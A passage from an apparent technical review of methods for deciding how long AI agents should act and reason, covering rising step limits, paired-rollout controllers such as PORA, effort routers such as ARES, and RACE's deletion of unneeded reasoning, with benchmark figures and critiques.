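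With the 7B model, the TTI-style schedule beat both fixed limits on AppWorld but did worse than either on BFCL. With the 14B model, it beat both on BFCL but fell between them on AppWorld. The linear schedule beat both fixed limits on both benchmarks with both models, so these results support raising the limit gradually but not the multiplicative pattern in particular. They don't test the whole of TTI, because Zhang and colleagues used its schedule with a different learning algorithm and their own stages. The 7B figures average three training runs, while each 14B figure comes from one.

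### Letting successful attempts set the limit

A schedule that only rises can't correct a limit that is already too high. Zhang and colleagues therefore set the limit K from the lengths of the agent's last 100 successful trajectories:

K_new = (1 − α)K + α(P₉₀ + Δ)

P₉₀ is the number of steps that 90% of those successes stay within. Δ, set to 10, adds room for exploration, and α, set to 0.1, controls how fast the limit adjusts. If P₉₀ is 20, the target is 30 steps. After one update, a limit of 15 rises to 16.5, and a limit of 50 falls to 48.

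A successful run can't be longer than the current limit, so without the extra room Δ, the recorded lengths could only keep the limit the same or lower it. When Zhang and colleagues set Δ to 0, the limit fell to about 7 steps and the success rate on AppWorld fell to 15.4%.

The automatic limit had the best average in every column, but this comparison leaves out a fixed limit of 30. In separate runs, the 7B model with that limit solved about 60% of AppWorld tasks in at least one of eight attempts, compared with 56.9% for the automatic method. The automatic method therefore hasn't been shown to beat a well-chosen fixed limit, though it can save the operator from training several agents to find one. It also reached a 50% success rate with 28% fewer tokens than training with a fixed limit of 50.

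The automatic method's results depend heavily on its own settings. On AppWorld, the success rate was 12.1% with Δ at 5, 39.5% at 10, 25.9% at 15 and 33.1% at 20. With Δ at 5 or 15, the method would have done worse than both schedules. The gaps between neighboring settings exceed the 2.4-point standard deviation between runs of the method, although Zhang and colleagues describe them as comparable to the variation between training runs. They also say that the limit stabilizes, but its standard deviation was 12.8 steps over the last 50 updates, around a final value of 28.

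*Long-MDR* (Tai, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) applied a rising limit on tool calls to a newer model, Qwen3.5-9B. Its agent, which researches questions about images, could make up to 25 calls per attempt during the first five training updates, 50 during the next ten and 75 during the last ten. The average number of calls rose from 14.3 to 21.7, and wrong attempts used more calls than correct ones throughout.

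The clearest benefit of starting with a low limit is that it saves time. Generating the attempts for one update took Tai and colleagues an average of 14.8 minutes in the first stage and 25.3 minutes afterward. It is less clear whether the schedule also made the agent better. Early on, a run with 75 calls from the start did about as well as one with 25, but then it declined. The run with 25 calls also declined when Tai and colleagues kept using a stronger model as a teacher, as they did in the run with 75, so the teacher may have caused the decline. In the main run, they turned the teacher off after five updates and later returned to an earlier checkpoint to restore the variety of the agent's actions, so the improvement can't be attributed to the rising limit alone.

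### Training for hundreds of tool calls

In *MiroThinker*, the MiroMind Team trained a research agent with a limit of 600 tool calls and does not describe raising that limit during training. Before reinforcement learning, the agent learned to use tools by imitating trajectories from stronger models. It then learned to prefer trajectories with correct answers to those with wrong ones, without any rule about how many steps a good trajectory should have. This preparation may explain why a high limit caused less trouble than it did for Gemma, which had no such preparation. But Tai and colleagues also started with 27,000 demonstrations and still report slow early progress with a high limit, so imitation alone may not be enough.

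The MiroMind Team also filtered the trajectories used in reinforcement learning, discarding successful ones that had more than five network failures in a row or pointlessly repeated the same action. This addresses the problem Shen and colleagues found at a limit of 20, where a correct answer made useless actions more likely. But the filter catches only obvious waste, and the trained agent still made redundant tool calls.

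Long attempts also fit badly into ordinary training batches. If the program updates the model as soon as enough attempts have finished, short attempts fill the batch and the agent learns mostly from tasks it can finish quickly. *MiroThinker* returns unfinished tasks to a queue for the next round. *MiroThinker-1.7 & H1* also gives slow attempts priority so that difficult tasks aren't left out of training for long.

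*MiroThinker* keeps only the five most recent tool results in context and truncates very long ones. A smaller language model also extracts the relevant parts of each web page before the agent sees it. The MiroMind Team reports that dropping old results didn't reduce performance. A fact from an old page can remain in context if the agent wrote it down in its reasoning.

Reinforcement learning made the 30-billion-parameter agent's trajectories much longer and raised its accuracy by 8 to 10 points on average. The MiroMind Team presents this as evidence that deeper interaction improves performance. However, the training may also have improved the agent's searches and its judgment of sources, so the extra steps may not account for the whole gain. The agent's reasoning also grew longer and sometimes became repetitive. TTI had the opposite effect, so training an agent to act more doesn't necessarily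 make it think less at each step.

### Training on parts of a long task

By March 2026, the MiroMind Team had shifted its attention from the number of steps to their quality. *MiroThinker-1.7 & H1* adds a training stage that rewrites a single step from a successful trajectory to improve it, then trains the model on the rewritten step alone, with everything before it as context. This avoids having to infer from a final reward which of several hundred steps was useful. The small version of the new agent scored 67.9% on BrowseComp, compared with 41.2% for the 30-billion-parameter agent of November 2025.

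The new agents have a lower limit of 200 or 300 steps per attempt, but the total allowed for a question isn't necessarily smaller. If an attempt reaches the limit without an answer, the agent discards everything and starts again from the question, up to five times. With a limit of 300, it could take 1,800 steps over six attempts. Restarting removes the effect of earlier mistakes but also loses every fact the agent found.

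Lengthening tasks gradually can help even without an environment to explore. *h1* (2025) chained school mathematics problems together and trained a small model on progressively longer chains, from one problem to five. Accuracy on chains of five rose from 3.57% to 9.82%. Part of the benefit of a rising step limit may come from learning easier tasks first rather than from anything specific to interaction.

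*Depth Before Breadth* (November 2026) shortens the task by starting training near the end of a successful trajectory, then moves the starting point backward. In the date library, the agent might first start with the faulty rule on screen and only have to repair and test it. Later it would start before opening the file, and finally from the programmer's request. At first only a few decisions share credit for the reward, yet the agent doesn't learn that every task ends within five steps. The method then adds starting points the agent has reached itself, which matters because an agent that always starts from someone else's good position gets little practice recovering from its own mistakes.

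## Predicting the value of longer reasoning before each action

A developer can add a small controller to an agent, without retraining it, to set how many tokens the agent may use for reasoning before each action. The controller can take into account the latest observation and the remaining budget, whereas a single effort level for the whole task can't adjust to what the agent finds, and laddering raises effort only after an attempt has failed. The hard part is estimating the benefit of longer reasoning, which may appear only many steps later, for example as a repair that the agent never has to make.

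### Finishing the same task twice

In *PORA*, Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measure the benefit of longer reasoning before an action by experiment. During training, they stop an agent partway through a task, save its history, environment, memory, remaining budget and random state, and then finish the task twice from that point. These two runs are called paired rollouts. In most of their tests, the agent can use up to 128 reasoning tokens for its next action in one run and up to 1,024 in the other. The same policy sets all later token limits in both runs, so they start to differ only because of that first limit.

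Suppose the agent working on the date library is about to edit the leap-year rule. With the short allowance, it might fix the year 2000 but break the year 1900 and need several more steps to correct the error, while with the long allowance it might write the full rule at once. The longer reasoning uses up to 896 extra tokens but could save thousands later.

Let Y be the final quality of a run and C its total processing from the saved state to the end, including retries and failed requests. With s for the short allowance and l for the long one, each pair yields two labels:

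q = Y_l − Y_s

g = (C_s − C_l) / max(C_s, C_l)

A positive q means the long allowance improved the result, and a positive g means it reduced total processing. If the short run takes 10,000 tokens and the long run 8,000, g is 0.2.

The label q is a sample of the value of computation under the agent's current behavior, rather than the best possible behavior. Once the controller changes, the agent will use its saved budget differently, so the labels become outdated. Yan and colleagues therefore collected a second round of pairs for one of their benchmarks, AppWorld.

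The labels are noisy because each run happens only once. Suppose the agent would succeed 50% of the time after a short thought and 60% after a long one. If the two runs are independent, half of all pairs show no difference, 30% favor the long thought and 20% favor the short one. The average difference would need almost 200 pairs from similar states to reach two standard errors.

### The decision score

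PORA's controller is a tiny neural network with between 2,400 and 4,960 adjustable parameters. Its inputs describe how well the observations so far match the task, how many tool calls have failed, and what remains unfinished, such as missing evidence or a pending write. From these it predicts q and g. It then computes a score,

U = q̂ + λĝ − p_O·O − p_H·H

where q̂ and ĝ are the predictions and λ is the weight on processing savings, set to 0.05. The controller requests the long allowance if U is at least zero. O and H measure pressure on the remaining budget, and training adjusts their prices, p_O and p_H. With B tokens in the full budget, b tokens left, N decisions left including this one, and allowances κ_s and κ_l, they are

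O = (κ_l − κ_s)/b × (N − 1)/N

H = max(0, κ_s(N − 1) − max(0, b − κ_l)) / B

and neither can exceed 1. O rises as the extra tokens take up a larger share of what is left. H is positive only if a long thought now would leave too little for short thoughts at every later step. Both are zero at the last decision, when there is nothing to save for.

In this example, the predictions and remaining budgets are invented, but the full budget of 8,192 tokens and the starting weight of 0.05 for both terms are PORA's. With ten decisions remaining, the controller predicts that a long thought will raise the chance of success by 2 percentage points and cut processing by 20%, so q̂ + λĝ = 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.03.

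| Tokens left | O | H | Priced pressure | U | Allowance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0.269 | 0 | 0.013 | 0.017 | Long |
| 1,200 | 0.672 | 0.119 | 0.040 | −0.010 | Short |

If the agent has 1,200 tokens left, a long allowance of 1,024 would leave 176 for nine later decisions. Those decisions need 1,152 tokens even if each gets only the short allowance of 128. The same predicted benefit therefore justifies the longer reasoning in the first case but not in the second.

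At these prices, budget pressure can subtract at most 0.10 from the score, so it changes a decision only when the decision is already close. Yan and colleagues replayed 6,245 recorded decisions from AppWorld and found that removing both price terms changed 12 of the controller's requests and only three of the allowances the agent received. Removing the predicted quality gain changed 2,951 requests but only 1,002 allowances.

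Requests and allowances differ because handwritten rules can overrule the controller. On AppWorld, these rules permit at most six ordinary long allowances per task, and only after the agent has consulted enough of the sources it needs. The budget alone would impose nearly the same limit, since seven long and thirteen short allowances would exceed its 8,192 tokens. Much of the allocation on AppWorld therefore comes from the rules and the budget rather than from what the controller learned.

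In one AppWorld task, the agent had to order the items on a shopping list. It received 15 short allowances and five long ones. It got a short allowance for reading the list and long ones, late in the task, for checking the cart and completing the order. It finished with about 1,100 tokens left.

### PORA against fixed allowances

The most informative comparison is with the same agent given a fixed allowance, either always short or long whenever the budget rules permit. In the memory tests, which come from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, the agent stores facts from earlier conversations and later answers questions about them. Depending on the test, it keeps the facts as labeled records, in a store that it searches by similarity, or in a running summary. The last column gives the best of up to six existing methods, including BATS.

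| Setting | Tasks | Always short | Always long | PORA | Best outside method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory, records | 155 | 74.2% | 73.5% | 77.4% | 44.5% |
| Memory, similarity search | 155 | 71.0% | 74.8% | 81.3% | 49.7% |
| Memory, summary | 155 | 79.4% | 83.9% | 81.3% | 63.9% |
| Programming problems | 126 | 68.3% | 73.0% | 73.8% | 73.0% |
| Retail service | 40 | 70.0% | 70.0% | 72.5% | 72.5% |
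| Mathematics | 500 | 91.8% | 95.0% | 95.4% | 95.6% |

PORA did better than both fixed reasoning allowances in five of the six settings, but on summary memory, always using the long allowance got four more questions right. The retail difference was only one task out of 40. On AppWorld, PORA solved 30.9% of 417 tasks, compared with 27.3% for the best outside method, but it is unclear whether the controller helped because there are no fixed-allowance results for comparison.

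PORA led the outside methods on memory by between 17 and 33 percentage points. The same agent still led them by 29.7, 21.3 and 15.5 points when its allowance was always short, so most of the lead must come from differences between the agents other than the controller, such as their prompts and search procedures.

The evidence for the controller is weaker than the memory scores suggest. The 155 questions fall into only five groups that share conversation histories, so the study's significance test can't produce a p-value below 0.0625. With similarity-search memory, doubling the token budget lowered success from 81.3% to 75.5%, and halving it lowered success to 79.4%. The controller may work poorly with a budget it wasn't trained for, but chance could also explain changes of this size, and PORA's lead over always reasoning long with this memory is only 6.5 points.

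The memory controllers also had very little training data, only 24 artificial pairs each. The final AppWorld controller was first trained on 12 pairs and then updated with ten more. Only two of those ten differed in quality, so the update provided little data for learning when a longer thought improves the result.

The benefit was smaller or absent with two other models. On two kinds of memory, Mistral Small 3.2 solved more questions under PORA than under either fixed allowance, but on summary memory it did best when the allowance was always long. On similarity-search memory, it also used 54% more tokens under PORA than with the long allowance. Phi-4, tested only on labeled records, scored slightly lower under PORA than under either fixed allowance.

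### Fewer repairs on programming problems

The strongest evidence of savings comes from the programming problems, where PORA solved 93 and the always-long policy solved 92, with PORA using 50.6% fewer agent tokens. The controller for this setting also had far more training data, 2,397 pairs from 400 earlier problems.

But the allowances mean something different here. Every policy starts from the same first program. The always-short policy submits it unchanged, and the always-long policy revises it up to twice, using the largest allowance that fits the budget. PORA made 47 further requests to the model and the always-long policy made 245, so the savings come from skipping revisions, not from shortening the thought before each action.

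The controller's inputs include the results of the public tests, which the agent can see before submitting. Revising a program only when it fails those tests might save as many tokens as using the controller. None of the five policies compared follows this rule, so the result shows that indiscriminate revision wastes tokens. It doesn't show that predicting the value of reasoning requires a trained controller.

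To test the labels, Yan and colleagues shuffled them among the training states and refitted the controller. The number of problems it solved fell from 93 to 83, a statistically significant drop. But the controller with shuffled labels made only seven further requests, so it had mostly learned not to make them. A stricter test would make 47 requests on randomly chosen problems. Another version of the controller, which learned the value of each run separately instead of the difference between runs, solved 92 problems, so the benefit of learning from differences is still unproven.

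### Labeling the lowest sufficient effort

Yang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *ARES*, ask a narrower question: how little effort does the agent need to take the right next action? Their controller, which they call a router, chooses low, medium or high effort at each step for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. They label the training data as follows:

1. They take a successful trajectory, preferably the shortest of several that the agent produced at high effort.
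2. At each step, they give the agent the recorded history and sample its next action three times at each effort level.
3. They compare these actions with the recorded one. A tool call must name the same tool and the same key details, and a click must select the same element. A language model judges whether two search queries or messages mean the same thing.
4. The label is the lowest effort level that reproduces the recorded action all three times.

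If low effort matches the recorded action twice and medium effort matches it three times, the label is "medium". GPT-5 then writes a few sentences explaining why the label suits the step. The router, a small model (Qwen3-1.7B), learns to generate this kind of explanation and then the label. Without the explanations, its success rate on retail tasks fell from 54.8% to 51.3%.

Yang and colleagues point out that these labels assume every earlier choice was right, so the router gets no practice in recovering from a bad one. The labels also provide only one good sequence of choices per task, with nothing to compare it to. A second stage of reinforcement learning addresses both problems. The router chooses the effort level at each step of a full attempt and receives 5 points for a success, minus the average penalty per step (0.2 for low effort, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high). Failed attempts incur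 no effort penalty, since otherwise the router could gain by failing with low effort.

The table shows success rates for the agent with fixed effort and with the router. Token savings are relative to always using high effort.

| Tasks | Always medium | Always high | Router | Reasoning tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail service | 47.3% | 54.8% | 54.8% | 35.2% |
| Retail, after reinforcement learning | 47.3% | 54.8% | 58.5% | 52.7% |
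| Airline service | 42.0% | 38.0% | 36.0% | 22.3% |
| Airline, after reinforcement learning | 42.0% | 38.0% | 42.0% | 84.8% |
| Web research | 34.0% | 42.7% | 41.3% | 41.8% |
| WebArena | 42.6% | 45.0% | 46.5% | 45.3% |

The router came close to the success rate of high effort with far fewer reasoning tokens. Its leads in success were small, about two tasks on WebArena and four on retail. On airline tasks, the trained router matched an agent that always used medium effort but used 36% more reasoning tokens. An operator who tried the three fixed settings first would have had no reason to add the router for airline tasks.

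The router also worked on gpt-oss-120b, a model six times larger, without further training. With the router, the agent scored 65.2% on retail tasks and used 23% fewer reasoning tokens than at high effort, where it scored 67.8%. At medium effort, it scored 62.0% with about a quarter of the tokens it used with the router.

On WebArena, the router mostly chose low effort for the first few steps. It chose high effort most often when the agent went back to an earlier page or changed its plan. This pattern fits the advice to stop and think after a surprising observation, but it doesn't show that the extra thought helped.

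The token counts behind these savings appear to cover only the agent, but the router also has to read the history and write its explanation at every step. After reinforcement learning, the agent averaged 286 reasoning tokens per step on retail tasks, so an explanation of several sentences adds noticeably to the total, even from a much smaller model.

Yang and colleagues argue that switching effort within one model preserves the cache, whereas switching models requires processing the history again. The first claim is doubtful for gpt-oss, because its effort level is part of the system prompt and changing it alters the beginning of the context.

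### Success at the step or effect on the whole task

ARES measures whether an agent takes the same action with less reasoning, while PORA measures whether more reasoning improves the result or reduces the processing needed, so their results can differ. In the date library, the recorded agent opened the source file right after the failed test. At low effort, it might search the code for "leap" instead and find the same rule one step later. ARES would label low effort insufficient because the action differs. PORA's paired rollouts would show equal quality and slightly more processing at low effort.

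PORA's measure is closer than ARES's to what an operator wants to know, but its labels are noisy and each one requires finishing a task twice. An ARES label requires nine samples of a single action, none of which the agent has to carry out. ARES had 43,358 labeled steps for its customer-service tasks, while PORA's memory controllers had 24 pairs each.

Only one experiment compares the two kinds of label within the same system. On summary memory, Yan and colleagues trained one controller on whole-task results and another on labels that covered only the current turn. The controllers scored 78.7% and 77.4%, a difference of two questions, which is too small to show which kind of label is better. The second stage of ARES is somewhat better evidence for training on whole-task results, because it raised success on retail tasks by 3.7 points and cut token use by 27% compared with training the router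 on step labels alone. But it also gave the router more training, which may account for some of the improvement.

Jali, Nayak and Joshi (2026), in *Not All Turns Are Equally Hard*, skip step labels altogether. Their controller sets a token limit for each part of a mathematics problem, and its reward depends on the whole solution:

reward = correct − λ · max(0, tokens used − B)

Here "correct" is 1 or 0 and B is the budget for the problem. With B at 5,000, the controller scored 58.5%, compared with 59.1% for an untrained model that set the limits. The controller used more than a third fewer tokens. Every limit in a solution shares one reward, so credit assignment is harder than with paired rollouts, which change a single decision.

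Giving the controller all the upcoming sub-questions saved another 12% of tokens at the largest budget. This supports the idea that the right amount of reasoning at one step depends on later steps, but an agent usually can't see those in advance. The problems also involved no tools or observations, and Jali and colleagues leave tool-using agents to future work.

### Environments that can't go back

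PORA's paired rollouts require restoring the environment to a saved state at any chosen step of a task. ARES can label steps from recorded text, but its reinforcement learning has to start the same task many times, so it must restore the task's starting state each time.

*Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes the agent's context, which a program can always cut back, from changes to the outside world, which the program may be able to undo only in part. *WebOperator* (2025) notes that a destructive action on a website can invalidate earlier saved states, including the one where the task began. A developer cannot run paired rollouts of a conversation with a real customer, because the customer would remember the first run during the second.

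Restoring a coding environment is easier but still takes more than deleting the latest messages from the history. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) explains that installing a package or deleting a file changes the disk, while running programs hold file contents in memory. If the sandbox restores only the files, a program may keep using contents that are no longer on the disk. DeltaBox restores files and memory together in an average of 1.86 milliseconds. *SPROUT* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) saves the disk and the agent's context after every turn and forbids background programs, so that nothing important exists only in memory. Fast restoration reduces the time needed for paired rollouts, but only inside a sandbox.

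Yan and colleagues acknowledge that not every environment can be restored, and they trained the memory controllers on artificial tasks. Dao, Ganai and colleagues (2026), in *DIRECT*, also used artificial tasks to train a controller, which chooses between planning models for a robot, some with reasoning and some without. Running every planner on every physical scene was impractical, so they had a model invent tasks for images of scenes, ran the planners on those tasks and used another model to judge the plans. The controller matched or exceeded a stronger planner's success rate on a real robot arm, with up to 65% less delay. The alternatives only need to be run during training, so a controller trained on artificial tasks can still be useful in an environment that can't be restored, if those tasks resemble the real ones.

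### A trigger from the model's internal state

Liang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry of Divergence*, avoid paired rollouts by reading the model's hidden state, the numbers it computes internally as it processes the context. They record this state as a vector hₜ at each turn and calculate its latest change, vₜ = hₜ − hₜ₋₁. The direction of that change relative to the previous one is

κₜ = (vₜ · vₜ₋₁) / (‖vₜ‖ ‖vₜ₋₁‖)

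A κₜ near 1 means the state keeps moving in the same direction, and a κₜ near −1 means it has reversed. Failed attempts had lower values on average, so the controller turns reasoning on when κₜ falls below a threshold, such as −0.20. It always allows reasoning in the first two turns, before κₜ is defined.

Across retail and airline tasks with two Qwen3 models, the agent's average success rate was 24.1% without reasoning, about 35.3% when it always reasoned, and 39.6% when a trigger based on internal signals decided when it should reason. Choosing when to reason therefore added only about four points over always reasoning. The 39.6% figure uses the better of two internal signals in each setting, with a threshold that varied between settings. The direction signal alone gives 39.4%, so picking the better signal made little difference.

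Reasoning only in the first two turns averaged 34.9%, almost the same as reasoning in every turn. It did better on retail tasks but worse on airline tasks, where the larger model scored 28.0% with early reasoning and 36.4% with reasoning in every turn. No fixed schedule was best in every setting, which supports using a controller that adapts to the task. The controller described here needs access to the model's internal state, so it can't work with commercial models that return only text.

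## Training the agent to decide when to reason

Instead of adding a controller, a developer can train the agent itself to reason before some actions and not others. Some commercial models already work this way. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Steering thinking*, Claude decides whether and how much to think, and the amount can vary from step to step in a long task. Research on smaller models shows in more detail how such training can work.

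### Planning only at some steps

Paglieri and colleagues, whose paper first appeared in September 2025, trained an agent that can write a new plan at any step or continue with its old one. If the model's output begins with a plan, the new plan replaces the old one in the context. Otherwise the output contains only an action. They define the benefit of a new plan as

A_plan = E[V(c, p_new) − V(c, p_old)]

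where V(c, p) is the future reward the agent can expect in context c if it follows plan p. This is the value of computation again, with the plan as the result. Against this benefit they set tokens, delay and instability, which has the form

C_noise = k · f · (1 − Q)

where f is how often the agent plans, Q is the average quality of its plans and k is a constant. Frequent planning therefore does more harm when the plans are bad. Nobody calculates these quantities during training. An agent that replans too often earns less reward, and reinforcement learning is supposed to correct the habit.

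Paglieri and colleagues first tested Llama-3.3-70B without further training, running it 100 times in each of two environments. In Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft, the agent collects resources, makes tools and fights monsters to unlock 22 achievements. In Partially Observable Graph Search, the agent looks for a target in a network but sees only the connections near its position. Both environments pause while the agent thinks, so delay does no harm.

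In Crafter, the model scored 0.343 when it never planned, 0.379 when it planned every four steps and 0.349 when it planned at every step. Planning at every step used 38,800 output tokens, over three times as many as planning every four steps, and lost most of the gain over never planning. In the graph task, the agent that always planned returned most often to the position it had just left, as we would expect if its behavior were unstable, though the agent that never planned also backtracked a lot.

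The paper concludes that each task has a best planning frequency somewhere between never planning and planning at every step, but its results with other models fit this less well. Llama-3.1-8B did much worse in Crafter the more often it planned. On the graph task, Gemini 2.5 Flash did best with no plan or with roughly one plan at the start. It also did badly in Crafter when it planned at every step, partly because it confused the tag that marks a plan with the tags it normally uses for reasoning.

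A model told to plan only when necessary tended to plan always or never, so Paglieri and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B in two stages. It first imitated 1,024 Crafter trajectories from the 70B model, which had planned at a fixed interval of between 2 and 12 steps in each one. The agent could learn from these how to alternate between planning and acting, but not when it needed a plan, because the interval didn't depend on what was happening in the game. It had to learn that in the second stage, through reinforcement learning on the game's reward. A comparison agent learned from the same trajectories with the plans removed.

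| Training | Never plans: score | Output tokens | Chooses when to plan: score | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning only | 0.274 | 505 | 0.210 | 10,819 |
| Imitation only | 0.286 | 992 | 0.343 | 1,870 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 0.298 | 878 | 0.387 | 1,714 |

Without the imitation stage, the option to plan made the agent worse. With both stages, the small model slightly outscored the 70B model's best result and used 85% fewer tokens. But Paglieri and colleagues tested constant planning only in untrained models, so they haven't shown that a trained agent does better by deciding when to plan than by planning on a fixed schedule.

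*Think Fast and Slow* (2026) comes closer to this comparison. It trained some versions of Qwen2.5-7B to reason at one fixed depth and another to choose among four depths at each step. On ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks, the adaptive agent succeeded 92.5% of the time with 1,739 tokens. The agent that always used the deepest level succeeded 86.5% of the time with 4,641 tokens, and the one that always used the shallowest succeeded 76.5% of the time with 357. These success rates are consistent with a test of 200 tasks. If that was the test size, the adaptive agent solved 12 more tasks than the agent that always reasoned at the deepest level, a lead of about two standard errors.

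In a further Crafter experiment, Paglieri and colleagues penalized the agent for every planning token. It planned less often and wrote shorter plans, but its score hardly changed. They suggest that a well-trained agent no longer needs to write down everything it has learned to plan. If so, much of the benefit of plans in Crafter may come from learning with them, because the agent that imitated the same actions without plans stayed far behind.

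The learned timing was also far from perfect. GPT-5 mini judged that 20% of the final agent's plans were completed within 15 steps and that 41% were replaced for a good reason, compared with 16% and 35% before reinforcement learning. At least 39% of the final agent's plans therefore met neither standard, though it may have completed some of them later. Plan quality also limited the agent. It eventually mined a diamond when given plans written by a person, but never did so with its own plans.

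### How long a thought stays useful

Ordinary reasoning can also support more than one action. In *When Should Agents Think?*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this with successful trajectories from Qwen3.5-9B, an open-weight model. They deleted all reasoning after a certain step but kept the actions and observations. At each later step, they had the model generate the next action four times and counted how often it matched the recorded one. Some thoughts supported only the next action, while others were enough for several.

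Generating actions again and again is slow, so their training method, RACE (Reasoning Adaptation through Cross-Turn Estimation), relies on a cheaper signal. A model can score text that already exists much faster than it can generate new text. For each recorded action a with M tokens, the method computes the average log-probability

ℓ(a | c) = (1/M) Σ log π(aₘ | c, a₁ … aₘ₋₁)

in a context c. If deleting a thought barely lowers this number, the model would probably still take the action. Cheng and colleagues found that small falls generally went with reliable recovery of the action and larger falls with less reliable recovery.

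The test then goes through a trajectory in order:

1. It always keeps the reasoning before the first action.
2. At the next step, it deletes the reasoning and scores the current action and every later one again. All other remaining reasoning stays in place.
3. If no action's score falls by more than 0.001, the deletion stands. Otherwise the reasoning goes back.
4. It moves to the following step, with all accepted deletions still in effect.

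Suppose the agent in the date library reasoned before each of its four actions. The falls in this table are invented.

| Reasoning deleted before | Fall for opening the file | Fall for editing the rule | Fall for rerunning the tests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening the file | 0.0004 | 0.0003 | 0.0001 | Deleted |
| Editing the rule | – | 0.3500 | 0.0002 | Kept |
| Rerunning the tests | – | – | 0.0006 | Deleted |

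The agent's first thought probably already included the plan to find the faulty rule, so the agent didn't need another thought to open the file. The thought in which it worked out the exception for years divisible by 400 remains because the edit depended on it.

The threshold is strict. For an action of 20 tokens, a fall of 0.001 per token lowers the probability of the whole action by only 2%. However, each comparison uses the already shortened trajectory, so small falls can add up. After 20 deletions, a late action of that length could have lost a third of its original probability even though every deletion passed the test.

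### From deletions to training

RACE uses the deletions in two stages. The first trains Qwen3.5-9B to imitate successful trajectories from the larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro, after the test has shortened them. The examples therefore include some steps with reasoning and some where the agent acts without it.

The second stage is reinforcement learning on the agent's own rollouts. The method applies the deletion test to each successful rollout. At every step where the test would remove the reasoning, the update still reinforces the action but leaves out the reasoning, so the final reward no longer makes that reasoning more probable. The method also adds a small term that makes the model more likely to end its reasoning immediately at such steps. Failed rollouts go through the ordinary update.

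RACE addresses part of the credit assignment problem by checking whether an action would have been about as likely without the thought before it.

The table gives success rates and average reasoning tokens per task for Qwen3.5-9B. Standard training means imitating the full trajectories, followed by ordinary reinforcement learning. AdaptThink is an earlier method that Cheng and colleagues adapted for agents. It gives successful attempts a bonus reward proportional to the share of steps without reasoning.

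| Benchmark | Standard training | AdaptThink | RACE | Tokens saved by RACE against standard training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceWorld (simulated experiments) | 74.55%; 2,073 | 64.49%; 1,252 | 73.28%; 1,403 | 32.3% |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 52.00%; 2,702 | 44.60%; 748 | 53.40%; 535 | 80.2% |
| AppWorld (simulated apps) | 65.30%; 3,545 | 68.72%; 2,381 | 65.13%; 1,900 | 46.4% |
| DeepSearch (questions that need search) | 35.75%; 2,163 | 33.50%; 1,481 | 35.00%; 822 | 62.0% |

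RACE's success rates are within 1.4 percentage points of those from standard training. On each benchmark, the difference is less than one standard error if the scores are independent. The savings are so large that they are unlikely to be due to chance.

AdaptThink solved 21 more of AppWorld's 585 tasks than RACE did, but used 25% more reasoning tokens. That lead is only about 1.3 standard errors, but AdaptThink is far simpler and needs no deletion test. RACE's nine-point lead on ScienceWorld is more convincing, though Cheng and colleagues don't specify whether AdaptThink also got the imitation stage, which could account for some of the gap.

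Most of the savings depend on using the test during reinforcement learning. After the imitation stage alone, the shortened examples reduced reasoning by only 4% to 20%. When Cheng and colleagues followed that stage with ordinary reinforcement learning, reasoning increased again, reaching 8,574 tokens per task on AppWorld. Apparently, an agent that has learned to skip unnecessary thoughts will start generating them again if they are rewarded along with the rest of a successful attempt.

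RACE also saved tokens in different ways on different tasks. By the end of training, the agent acted without reasoning at 70% of steps on ScienceWorld and more than half on WebShop and AppWorld, but at only 6% on DeepSearch. Its large saving on DeepSearch must therefore come mainly from shorter thoughts, which the deletion test doesn't directly encourage. On ScienceWorld, the agent reasoned at fewer steps but generated longer thoughts. Under TTI, per-step reasoning shrank without any test of where the agent needed it.

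In one ScienceWorld trajectory, the agent had to make violet paint. It reasoned at length about how to combine red and blue, then tried to pick up the red paint. The environment returned a message that the agent couldn't pick up a liquid and should pour it instead. After reasoning again briefly, the agent poured the red paint into a glass cup, then added the blue, mixed them and finished the task without further reasoning. This hand-picked example fits the advice to think after an unexpected observation. It also shows the agent learning from one failed action how the tools worked, which its long initial reasoning couldn't determine.

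### Thoughts that would have changed the actions

The main objection to RACE is that its test holds the recorded actions fixed, so it can find reasoning the agent didn't need for those actions, but not reasoning that would have led to better ones.

In the date library example, a quick edit might fix the year 2000 but break 1900. If the agent then repairs the error, the attempt succeeds and qualifies for the test. Because each error message makes the next repair fairly obvious, every recorded action may remain likely with most of the reasoning removed. RACE would then teach the agent to take the same detour with less thought. A longer thought before the first edit might have avoided the detour, but the trajectory doesn't contain that thought and the test never adds one. Yan and colleagues' paired rollouts can detect such a detour because each run continues with its own actions.

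Cheng and colleagues don't answer this objection directly, though their reinforcement learning stage comes closest. In that stage, the test uses new attempts generated by the agent instead of a fixed set from another model. If skipping a thought leads to failure, the attempt earns less reward. But they describe no reward for finishing in fewer steps, so an attempt that succeeds after unnecessary steps can earn as much as a direct one.

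The paper also doesn't report the number of steps per task, but its averages allow a rough estimate. Between the imitation stage and the end of reinforcement learning, the agent went from about 24 steps to 17 on ScienceWorld and from about 9 to 12 on WebShop, with little change on the other two benchmarks. The increase on WebShop could come from skipping reasoning or from completing more purchases. A comparison with standard training would be more useful, but the paper doesn't give the figures for one.

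The results weaken one version of the objection. If the skipped thoughts had been essential for finding good actions, success should have fallen well below that of standard training, and it didn't. More reasoning at the right steps might still have raised success. On AppWorld, the version whose reasoning grew back to 8,574 tokens solved 12 more tasks than RACE, but that difference is too small to settle the question.

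Other methods that learn from recorded actions have a similar blind spot. Jung, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Latent Agentic Reasoning*, replace most written thoughts with four vectors that the model computes internally and feeds back to itself. They train the model to reproduce the actions it took when it reasoned in words, so at this stage it can't learn that a different thought would have led to a better action. In a second stage, the agent chooses between the vectors and written reasoning at each step. If f is the share of steps that use the vectors, the main part of the reward is

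1 + 0.3f for a correct attempt

−0.3f for an incorrect one

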